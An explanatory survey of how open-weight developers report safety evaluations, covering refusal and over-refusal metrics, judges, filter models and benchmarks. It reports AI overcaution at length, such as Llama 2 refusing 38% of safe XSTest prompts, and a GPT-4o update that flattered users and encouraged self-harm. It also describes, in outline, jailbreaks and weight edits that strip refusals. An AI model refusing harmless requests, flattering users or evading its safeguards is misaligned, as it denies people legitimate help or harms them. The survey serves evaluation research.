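# Safety evaluations in open-weight model cards and technical reports: Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo

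## What model cards report and how safety is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (an API). Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta publishes Llama, Google publishes Gemma, Alibaba publishes Qwen, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes OLMo. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek release models under their own names. These developers usually publish documents along with the weights, and the documents may include safety evaluations, which test whether a model gives harmful answers, repeats prejudice, states falsehoods or could help someone carry out an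 attack.

### What developers release

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Most models loosely called "open source" are only open-weight. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers of these models publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. A fully open model, such as Ai2's OLMo, also comes with its training data, training code and evaluation code. Outsiders who want to check a safety claim can run their own test with the weights alone, but they need the evaluation code to rerun the developer's test.

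Developers often publish both a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. The base model has only been pretrained, and it continues the text it receives. The instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, and most refusal training happens at this stage. At this stage, Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour mixed with examples of helpful behaviour, then on pairs of good and bad answers. Readers can therefore infer little about the base model from the instruction-tuned model's refusal score.

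### Model cards and technical reports

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, proposing that every released model carry a standard record of one to two pages. The record has nine sections, from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and none of the section headings concerns deliberate misuse. The proposal was mainly aimed at systems that classify people or text, and its two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. It focused on test results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race, because commercial face recognition had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women and the failures had come to light only after companies put the systems into use.

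On Hugging Face, the website through which most open-weight models circulate, a model card is the README.md file in a model's repository. According to the site's *Model Cards* documentation, the file starts with metadata such as the licence, the training datasets and, for a derivative, the base model. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has a section for "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and a separate, optional "Societal Impact Assessment", where developers can state whether anyone has tested the model for violent content or non-consensual intimate imagery. *Building a model card*, part of a Hugging Face course for new users, tells them that they can leave out any section or publish a model without a card. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a standard for how complete an open release is, recommends that a card cover evaluation, risks and mitigations, but requires it to carry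 an open licence.

The safety content of a model card therefore depends on who wrote it. Three-quarters of the 500 most-downloaded models have some safety-specific field, but Chae and colleagues found that the text is often only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test procedure or the conditions under which safety breaks down.

Most of the detail, where there is any, is in the technical report, a longer paper in which the developer describes how it trained the model. Technical reports have no template, so a developer can give safety a long section or a single paragraph. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has a long section covering test design, training, results, weapons and cyberattack studies, and external filters.

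### The steps of a safety test

Most of the safety percentages in these documents come from the same procedure. Testers assemble a set of prompts, fix the model's settings and collect its answers. A judge then labels each answer, and the testers turn the labels into a score. Choices at every step can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models' scores.

Meta's testers wrote adversarial and borderline prompts for Llama 3. Adversarial prompts ask for something harmful, either directly or through a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around the model's training. Borderline prompts only look harmful, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta used more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability and kept them internal. Public sets are smaller. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts and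 200 unsafe ones, which were made by changing safe prompts as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours and reserves 410 of them for final testing, so that attacks and defences can't be tuned on them.

Safety results also depend on the test settings. One is the system prompt, an instruction given to the model before the user's message. The largest Llama 2 chat model refused outright 38% of XSTest's safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Meta later dropped the prompt, partly in response to this finding. Another setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that a single run gave the same verdict as repeated runs 98.7% of the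 time when the model always chose the most likely next word, and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum answer length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for set phrases, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or fragments of words).

A model's answer can fall between compliance and refusal. Röttger and colleagues labelled such answers partial refusals. In one example, the model declines to discuss "killing time" at an airport but then lists ways to pass the time there. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate is almost 60% if partial refusals count. On harmful prompts, a partial answer may be what a developer wants. *FalseReject* (2025) credits a model both for refusing and for "safe partial compliance", in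 which it avoids the harmful content but still engages with the request.

**The judge** may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, or a second language model with written instructions. The choice can change the result a good deal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on one fixed set of answers from two Llama models under attack. On the same 520 answers from Llama 3 8B, the HarmBench classifier found an attack success rate of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool found 7.7%, and the first author, labelling by hand, found 5.0%.

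OpenAI's tool reads the answer without the question, and it flagged 34 answers that the human labeler had passed, nearly all of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks, most of them fake news and fake reviews. For the older Llama 2 model the two tools gave 3.5% and 4.4%, so whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 appears safer depends on which tool a developer uses. This is a worst case, since six of the eight judges put the two models within a point of each other. The hand labels also came from one person. Still, a gap of two or three points between reports that used different judges is weak evidence that one model is safer.

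**The score.** Three fractions recur. The violation rate is the share of test prompts to which the model gives an answer that breaks a stated content policy:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{answers that break the policy}}{\text{all test prompts}}$$

The attack success rate has the same shape, but its denominator consists of adversarial prompts or conversations:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that obtain a harmful answer}}{\text{all adversarial attempts}}$$

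Mazeika and colleagues write it formally as $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c(f(x_i), y)$. Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ attempts to draw out the behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In practice the two rates overlap, because Meta's violation-rate prompts include jailbreaks. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and its rate uses harmless prompts only:

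$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

Meta calls this the false refusal rate, and Röttger and colleagues speak of exaggerated safety.

### Why one rate is not enough

To see how the rates work together, suppose a tester tries three models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and every answer to a harmful prompt breaks the policy unless it is a refusal.

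| Invented model | Harmful prompts answered | Violation rate | Harmless prompts refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Discriminates | 8 of 100 | 8% | 12 of 100 | 12% |

A model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score on the harmful half. Meta's Llama 3 report describes such a model as "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest". Pooling the two halves does not help much, because a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything each handle 100 of the 200 prompts correctly and so get the same combined score.

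Safety training can make a model refuse more safe prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on increasing numbers of safety examples whose answers only stated a refusal. The model complied with 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 256 examples, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. Its compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench, a common public set, was already down to 3% at the start, so it could hardly fall further. A report that gave only the AdvBench figure would show a small improvement but omit the large drop in compliance with safe prompts. But when the training answers gave reasons instead of a bare refusal, compliance with safe prompts stayed above 70% with up to 1,024 examples.

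### Capability, behaviour and filtering

The safety results that developers report measure different things. Some measure what a model can do, some what it will do when a user asks, and some what a filter around it blocks. The Llama 3 report includes all three kinds and mostly keeps them separate, so it is a useful guide to the differences.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, such as through weapons or cyberattacks, regardless of whether it would normally refuse. One form is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a hazardous task with and without the model. Meta had 62 employee volunteers attempt simulated hacking challenges, first with the internet alone and then with Llama 3 405B as well, and found no significant gain from using the model.

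The violation and over-refusal rates measure behaviour. When Meta gave Llama 3 405B prompts designed to make it run malicious code, the model complied 10.4% of the time. Behaviour results can't replace capability results, or vice versa, because a model may refuse to do something dangerous that it is capable of, or comply and produce nonsense. Behaviour tests can count the nonsense as a safety failure. In their hand labels, Wan and colleagues scored step-by-step answers about weapons or hacking as successful attacks even if the steps would not have worked.

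Filtering is done by the system around the model. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that screens the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. On Meta's English prompts, screening the prompt and the answer together cut violations by 86% but raised false refusals by 102%. Applied to the third model in the invented example, those changes would reduce violations from eight to about one and raise over-refusals from twelve to about 24. Meta still expects developers to use such tools. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a secondary account of the later Llama 4 models, describes model-card materials that advise deploying them within a wider system of guardrails.

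Safety comparisons are misleading when only one system has a filter. Meta compared Llama 3 with models that included two complete commercial systems accessed through an API, so it reported Llama 3's results both with and without its safety filter, Llama Guard. If a table doesn't show which results include a filter, readers could attribute the filter's effect to the model, or judge a model less safe because it was tested without one.

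### Testing a model that anyone can alter

When a model is offered through an API, the developer decides which filters run and which version users get, so a test of the whole system roughly describes what the public uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't true of open-weight models. A safeguard meant to stop a model from giving harmful help can be an external filter or training. Users can choose not to run a filter released with the weights, because it is a separate program, and they can alter the effects of training by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples) or editing its weights directly. In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, one such edit, which suppresses refusal, outperformed a prompt-only attack by at least 58 percentage points according to every judge.

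The three kinds of result therefore differ in how well they hold once the weights are public. A score measured with a filter applies only to users who keep the filter. A violation rate describes the model as released, which is still useful because many people run it unchanged. But a company that fine-tunes the model on its own customer-service records can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which harmless fine-tuning had this effect. Capability results are the hardest for a user to undo, but further training can still add harmful skills beyond those measured. Developers need a tampering evaluation to cover these cases. It tests the model after its weights have been changed to remove safeguards or add harmful skills, and few open-weight developers report one.

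Open weights make testing easier in one respect, because an outsider can keep an exact copy of the release and test it for as long as they like, with any settings. This let Röttger and colleagues run Llama 2 with and without its system prompt. But outsiders may find problems too late for the developer to fix them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model or publish a better one, but copies already downloaded will still work.

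## Which safety documents accompany each release

All six developers publish model cards, but technical reports are less regular. Some come out with the weights, some follow months later and some never appear. Two or three releases from each developer, in date order, illustrate this.

| Developer | Release | Documents and dates | Safety material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | LLaMA | Card and report, February 2023 | One section of the report, on bias, toxicity and misinformation |
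| Meta | Llama 3 | Card, April 2024; report, July 2024 | A section of the card; a long section of the report |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Post and card, October 2026; full evaluation report to follow | Three short paragraphs in the post; detailed results in the card |
| Google | Gemma | Card and report, February 2024 | A table of safety benchmarks in each |
| Google | Gemma 2 | Card and report, June 2024 | A section of the report, including tests of cyberattack skills and persuasion |
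| Google | Gemma 4 | Card, April 2026; report, July 2026 | A short section in each, in words only |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Card, August 2023; report, September 2023 | A mention of safety examples in the training data |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 | Card, June 2024; report, July 2024 | A short multilingual test in the report |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Card, April 2025; report, May 2025 | No safety evaluation in the report; a separate report on a filter model |
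| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Post and card, September 2023; report, October 2023 | A short section of the report, on guardrails |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | Post and card, July 2024 | A warning in the card that the model has no moderation |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Post and card, October 2026 | A passage and a chart in the post, on cyber requests |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | Card, November 2023; report, January 2024 | A section of the report |
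| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Card and report, January 2025; journal paper, September 2025 | Passing mentions at first; later a long supplement |
| Ai2 | OLMo | Card and report, February 2024 | Toxicity and truthfulness scores in the report |
| Ai2 | OLMo 2 | Card, November 2024; report, December 2024 | A combined safety score |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | Card and report, November 2025; version 3.1, December 2025 | A combined safety score for the tuned models |

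DeepSeek's technical report on its next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dates from June 2026, and a V4.1 Flash model followed. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. For Qwen3.5, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cites an April 2026 report on Qwen3.5-Omni, a version that also handles sound.

Some later releases omit safety material that the same developer had published with earlier ones. Alibaba reported results for Qwen2 on harmful prompts in several languages, but included no such test in the Qwen3 report a year later. DeepSeek's first report had a section on safety evaluation, which the company dropped from the DeepSeek-V3 report in December 2024. Google published safety scores for the first Gemma but none for Gemma 4.

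### Cards that arrive before the report

According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, people could download Gemma 4 from 2 April 2026, but Google's technical report did not follow for another three months. Until then, the model card was the main safety document. One copy of Google DeepMind's card links to the code, the launch post and the documentation but not to a technical report, while the card on the base model's download page links to all four.

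The later report adds little about the testing. Its safety section has five short subsections and repeats the card's list of prohibited content and most of the card's summary of results. It also adds a paragraph on governance and a reference to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. Neither document includes the number of test prompts, a violation rate or a description of the judge.

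Meta has more than once released models with a card but no full technical report. It published a card for Llama 3 in April 2024 and the full report in July, with the larger Llama 3.1. For Llama 4, in April 2025, it published cards and a launch post but no technical report, which is partly why outsiders have had to write secondary accounts of those models.

Meta may document the safety of its latest open-weight release better than that of earlier ones. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026), Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed safety results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". It could already link to a methodology report for its capability benchmarks that day.

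Muse Spark Open also shows why a safety document has to match the exact weights. Meta gave the open version additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, so refusal results for the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 would describe a slightly different model. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) nevertheless presents the open version as an existing Meta model made downloadable.

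Mistral also changed its newest model, Large 4, between preview and release. It offered a public preview in early October 2026, then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that this training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. In its release post, Mistral charts how often each version refuses harmful cyber requests from three public test sets, which shows the effect of the extra training on this one behaviour. Mistral also writes that the model handles legitimate security work without unnecessary refusals, but the chart covers only malicious requests.

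It matters whether the report comes out before or after the model, because people adopt the model without waiting for the report. People downloaded one set of compressed copies of Meta's Muse Glimmer 136,783 times in one month.

### A card that relies on another model's report

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse Spark, meaning it was trained on Muse Spark's output. Its model card has a much longer safety section than Gemma 4's. Meta reproduces the card on *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for the compressed copies.

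Meta lists four areas of testing: content safety (refusal of harmful requests), agentic risk (what the model does when it can use tools), privacy, and a group of severe risks that it calls "preparedness". Privacy and agentic risk each have one row in the main benchmark table, next to scores for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Chemical and biological risk has a separate table with six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta describes its content safety test sets in general terms and reports no score for them.

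Meta inferred two of Glimmer's severe-risk ratings rather than basing them on tests of the model, and it labels both as inferred. It rated cyber and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower" because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings. This reasoning is plausible for general ability but less convincing for cyberattacks, because Meta designed Glimmer for long sequences of actions with tools, and those skills are useful to an attacker.

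Meta's Glimmer card cites the company's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026) for its methods. Meta concluded in that report that safeguards around Muse Spark reduced catastrophic risks enough for release in Meta AI, its own assistant. That conclusion doesn't apply to Glimmer, because someone who runs Glimmer on a laptop doesn't have Meta's safeguards around it. Readers still need the report's descriptions of the tests to interpret Glimmer's scores.

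A smaller problem is that Meta doesn't state in the card whether the safety tests used the full model or a compressed copy. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer, and it can change the model's answers. Meta measured the loss of accuracy on 15 common benchmarks and found it small.

### Safety material added in peer review

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with its first report on the model. DeepSeek mentioned safety only in passing in the report. It described a final training stage for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it attributed a weaker result on a Chinese factual quiz to refusals the model had learned from safety training.

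*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. In response to reviewers, DeepSeek added detail about the training data and safety. The supplement contains a safety report with results on public benchmarks, an in-house test in many languages and a jailbreak test. DeepSeek also described the filtering around its chat service and gave results with and without the filtering.

R1's weights had been public for eight months when the supplement appeared. The January report on the same model contained almost no safety evidence from the developer. A thin report therefore doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Readers also can't tell from the supplement how much of the testing took place before release.

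### Base models and tuned models

Hugging Face usually has separate pages for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On the card for the base Mistral 7B, Mistral warns that the pretrained model has no moderation mechanisms. On the tuned model's card, it repeats the warning, calls the model a quick demonstration and invites ideas for making it respect guardrails. Ai2 includes a safety score in its cards for the tuned Olmo 3 models but not in the base-model cards, which makes sense because it hasn't trained the base models to refuse anything.

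Google DeepMind uses a general Gemma 4 card on the page for the 31-billion-parameter base model. The card summarizes policy violations and unjustified refusals across all model sizes. According to a note above the benchmark table, the benchmark scores are for the instruction-tuned models, but the safety summary has no such note. Its results almost certainly come from the tuned models as well, since Google evaluates those models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* and describes its safety policies there as a guide for fine-tuning. Someone downloading the base model could easily assume that the summary describes that model.

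### Companion filter models

Several developers also release filter models like Llama Guard, which have their own cards and reports. Most are small language models that label text instead of answering it. If a filter flags a prompt or an answer, the chatbot's software typically shows a fixed refusal.

| Filter | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta, July 2024) | A list of hazard categories and a conversation that ends with a prompt or an answer | "Safe", or "unsafe" with the categories concerned |
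| ShieldGemma (Google, July 2024) | One written policy and a prompt, with or without the answer | "Yes" or "no" to whether the text breaks the policy |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (Alibaba, September 2025) | A prompt, with or without the answer | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", a harm category and, for an answer, whether it is a refusal |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (Alibaba, September 2025) | A prompt, then the answer one token at a time | A safety level as the answer grows |

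The streaming version exists because chatbots show an answer while they are still producing it. A filter that needs the complete text either delays the answer or reacts after the user has read part of it.

A one-word verdict can also become a score. ShieldGemma assigns a probability to each of its two possible replies, and a user can calculate

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

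and block any text for which $s$ is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text and blocks more harmless text. Alibaba's "controversial" label has a similar purpose: a strict service can treat such text as unsafe, and a permissive one can let it through.

To test a filter, developers run it on texts that people or other models have already labelled. They often report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags):

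$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A high F1 score shows that the filter can recognise harmful text in the test set. It does not measure how often Llama, Gemma or Qwen would produce such text, because this test does not run the main model.

A made-up case shows how far apart the two can be. Let $v$ be the main model's violation rate and $R$ the filter's recall on that model's harmful answers. The rate for the two together is

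$$v_{\text{system}} = v(1 - R)$$

Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful answers. It would reduce the violation rate from 2% to 0.2% for one main model, and from 60% to 6% for another. The filter's own report would be identical in both cases, so a user couldn't learn from it how often the main model would produce harmful answers with the filter removed. Even the 90% is uncertain in practice, because the filter may be worse at spotting a particular model's harmful answers than at spotting those in its test data.

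The difference between testing a safety filter and testing the model itself matters most for Qwen3. Readers looking for safety evidence on Qwen3 will quickly find Alibaba's detailed report on Qwen3Guard, but most of it covers how well the filter classifies text. Part of the report does concern the main models, because Alibaba used the filter's verdicts as a reward when it trained a small Qwen3 model further. If the same filter was then used to evaluate the model, harmful answers that the filter can't recognise could go undetected in both training and testing.

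A model card can also mention filters without naming them. Meta's card for Llama 3.1 describes tests of systems that combined Llama models with Llama Guard 3. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer has nearly the same sentence but refers only to "those safeguards". Meta's list of files released with the model includes no filter, so outsiders can't reassemble the system that Meta tested.

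## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

The newest open-weight releases come with few figures on refusal. Mistral's chart for Large 4 covers only malicious cyber requests. Meta gives no content safety score for Muse Glimmer and refers readers to the model card for Muse Spark Open's results. Google describes Gemma 4's refusals in words, not numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3 report has no safety evaluation, and Ai2 includes refusal in a combined score for Olmo 3. Most of the detailed evidence concerns older models, and much of it comes from three public tests or similar private ones.

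### Three public tests

HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, 400 of which use only text. Half of these are plain requests, a quarter come with a passage of context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The other 110 behaviours include an image. Mazeika and colleagues combined the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI to decide what counts as harmful, then wrote behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. They added the requests with context because a model does little extra harm by repeating what a search engine would find.

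HarmBench's judge is a language model trained to recognise the behaviours, and a separate program checks answers for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on three difficult kinds of answer: a refusal followed by compliance, a harmless paragraph on another subject, and a harmful answer to a different request. Many judges used in earlier papers made mistakes on these. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the HarmBench judge matches human labels about as well as GPT-4 does.

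A model's attack success rate on HarmBench also depends on the attack method, so a single figure means little unless the developer names the method. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 methods against 33 models and defences. They found that no method worked against all of them, no defence stopped every method, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Some developers report a model's pass rate, which is the share of harmful behaviours it resists. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a HarmBench pass rate of 62.75% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The developers' earlier model passed 95% with its default system prompt, although it had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. Their newer cybersecurity model, which the report describes, passed 93% with a system prompt and 98.25% when Llama Guard 3 was added. HarmBench contains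 no harmless requests, so these figures don't show how many ordinary security questions the models would refuse.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, which a model should answer, and 200 unsafe ones, which it should refuse. The safe prompts fall into ten types of 25, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. Each prompt is a single English sentence. Two people labelled each answer by hand, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of answers, depending on the model. Röttger and colleagues report separate refusal rates for the safe and unsafe prompts. They caution that a good result proves little because the prompts are short and simple, though a bad result does reveal a real weakness.

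*Do-Not-Answer* covers only harmful requests, but it defines harm more broadly than HarmBench. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 939 questions that they thought a responsible model should not simply answer. Besides crime and hate, the questions cover medical and legal advice, users in distress and users who treat the chatbot as a person. A safe answer can refuse, reject a false premise or give general advice with a disclaimer. Three annotators labelled the answers and settled disagreements by discussion. The score is the share of harmless answers.

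Scores on this test cluster near the top. Llama 2 7B gave three harmful answers, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16 and GPT-4 23. The two weakest models, Vicuna and ChatGLM2, gave 52 and 85, but even then 90.9% of ChatGLM2's answers were harmless. Because harmful answers are so rare, a judge's accuracy can also be misleading. GPT-4, used as a judge, classified 99.7% of Llama 2's answers correctly, but a judge that labelled every answer harmless would have done equally well. A more basic problem, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that refused everything would beat all the others.

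### Llama 2 and its human raters

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a refusal test for which Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, 1,351 of them single messages and 623 longer conversations. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a severe safety violation, 2 meant a mild or moderate one, and 3 meant a safe answer that was unhelpful or had other major faults. Meta counted an answer as a violation when most raters gave it a 1 or 2.

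The raters agreed closely on Llama 2, with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on models that broke the policy more often, so the labels for those models are less reliable for comparisons.

Llama 2's chat models had violation rates comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. Meta gives the rates in charts and warns that they depend on the prompts, the guidelines and the individual raters. The comparison somewhat favours Llama 2 because Meta drew the test prompts from the same risk categories that guided the model's safety training.

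Across the models, conversations produced more violations than single messages. Unqualified advice was relatively common among Llama 2's violations, sometimes because the model had left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". A missing disclaimer can count as one violation, the same as help with a serious crime, so the violation rate alone doesn't show how serious the failures were.

Falcon's violation rate was similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, so Meta's helpfulness rating was needed to tell the two models apart. Falcon's average rating was much lower. It tended to answer in one or two sentences, which left little room for harmful content but also made the answers less useful.

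Meta then measured false refusals in six experimental versions of the model, trained with different amounts of safety data. It used two sets of harmless prompts, its ordinary helpfulness test and a set of 210 borderline prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. A classifier identified the refusals.

| Harmless prompts | False refusals with the least safety data | False refusals with the most |
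|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 prompt) | 0.05% (8 prompts) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

The version with the most safety data refused 0.05% of the ordinary harmless prompts and 27% of the borderline ones. A developer could report either number as the over-refusal rate. The borderline figure is more useful for finding faults, while the ordinary figure is closer to what most users would notice.

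Refusals of borderline prompts nearly doubled as Meta added safety data, but the mean score from its automatic helpfulness rater stayed flat because such prompts are too rare in ordinary use to move the average much. The 27% rate was measured on an experimental version, not the released chat model.

Meta also recruited more than 350 people to look for failures by hand. It reported that, for the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from an average of 1.8 per tester per hour in an early round to 0.45 in a later one. Unlike a violation rate, this measure gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes. But it depends on who the testers are, and an outsider can't repeat the test with the same people.

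### Llama 3's paired rates

Meta routinely tested Llama 3 for over-refusal. Nearly every internal benchmark uses adversarial prompts to measure the violation rate and borderline prompts to measure the false refusal rate, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* charts the two rates together. One adversarial test of long conversations is an exception, because Meta had no borderline prompts for it.

Meta labels the competitors Comp. 1, 2 and 3 instead of naming them. It describes two as complete commercial systems and one as an open-source model that it ran itself. Meta says it withheld the names because outsiders can't reproduce results on its private prompts. This is fair to the competitors, but it prevents readers from comparing the results with what they know about those models. The absolute rates appear only as bars and points on the charts.

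With Llama Guard, the 405-billion-parameter model was at least as safe as the two commercial systems in every supported language, and Meta describes its false refusal rate as competitive. Without Llama Guard, it broke the policy much less often than the open-source model but refused more harmless prompts. In the long-document tests, Llama had lower violation and false refusal rates than Comp. 2, and it was safer than Comp. 1 but refused more harmless prompts. Llama would rank first in all these comparisons on safety alone, but counting false refusals too would keep it first only where it did better on both rates.

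Meta reports figures for the effect of Llama Guard 3 in eight languages. The filter can check only the model's answer or both the answer and the user's prompt. Each figure is the change from Llama 3's rate without the filter.

| Language | Violations, answer only | False refusals, answer only | Violations, prompt and answer | False refusals, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
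| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |

Checking only the answer gives most of the benefit of checking both the prompt and the answer, with far fewer false refusals. In English, it reduces violations by 75% and raises false refusals by a quarter, compared with using no checks. Checking the prompt as well reduces violations by 86% but doubles false refusals. A likely reason is that a borderline prompt looks dangerous by itself, while a good answer to it looks harmless. A service that handles many medical or security questions might reasonably check only the answers.

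The table gives only relative changes, so it can't show which language is safest. If Llama broke the policy on 10% of English prompts and 2% of Italian ones, the full filter would bring the rates down to 1.4% and about 1%. Italian would still be slightly safer, even though the filter reduces violations less in Italian. Relative changes in refusals are also hard to judge without the starting rate, since a doubling from 20% to 40% would bother many more people than a doubling from 2% to 4%.

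Safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, so Meta collected data for each one. It wrote some test prompts with native speakers and translated others from its English prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, and larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Results for the 405-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor guide to the safety of the small Llama models that people can run at home.

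### Mistral 7B with and without a guardrail prompt

Mistral took a different approach with its first model, released in September 2023, leaving the tuned model largely unmoderated and offering a system prompt that users could add if they wanted guardrails. Mistral tests this prompt on harmful questions in its report on the model. The company created the prompt, and published a note saying that the lack of moderation was intentional, shortly after Röttger and colleagues sent it examples of the model's unsafe answers.

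Röttger and colleagues then tested the model both ways on XSTest. In the table, a partial refusal mixes refusal with compliance.

| Model | Safe prompts refused fully / partly | Unsafe prompts refused fully / partly | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% / 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 2.5% | 0% |
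| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% / 12.5% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% / 2% | 0.5% |

On this test, the prompt improved Mistral's refusals of unsafe prompts far more than it increased mistaken refusals of safe ones. Full refusals rose by 64 percentage points on unsafe prompts and by about nine on safe prompts. Llama 2 already refused nearly all unsafe prompts without a system prompt. Adding one raised full refusals by two points on unsafe prompts and 24 points on safe ones. The prompt may have helped more against determined attackers, whom XSTest doesn't imitate.

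Mistral's results on either the safe or the unsafe prompts would be misleading alone. The unmoderated model did best of the five on safe prompts, fully refusing two of 250, but it also answered 128 of the 200 unsafe prompts.

The guardrails were also uneven. With the prompt, Mistral 7B refused to justify discrimination against many groups but agreed to justify it against transgender and disabled people. Röttger and colleagues think models often react to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole request. Llama 2, for instance, fully refused 24 of 25 prompts that mentioned violence in an obviously safe setting such as a game, even though it usually recognised the setting first.

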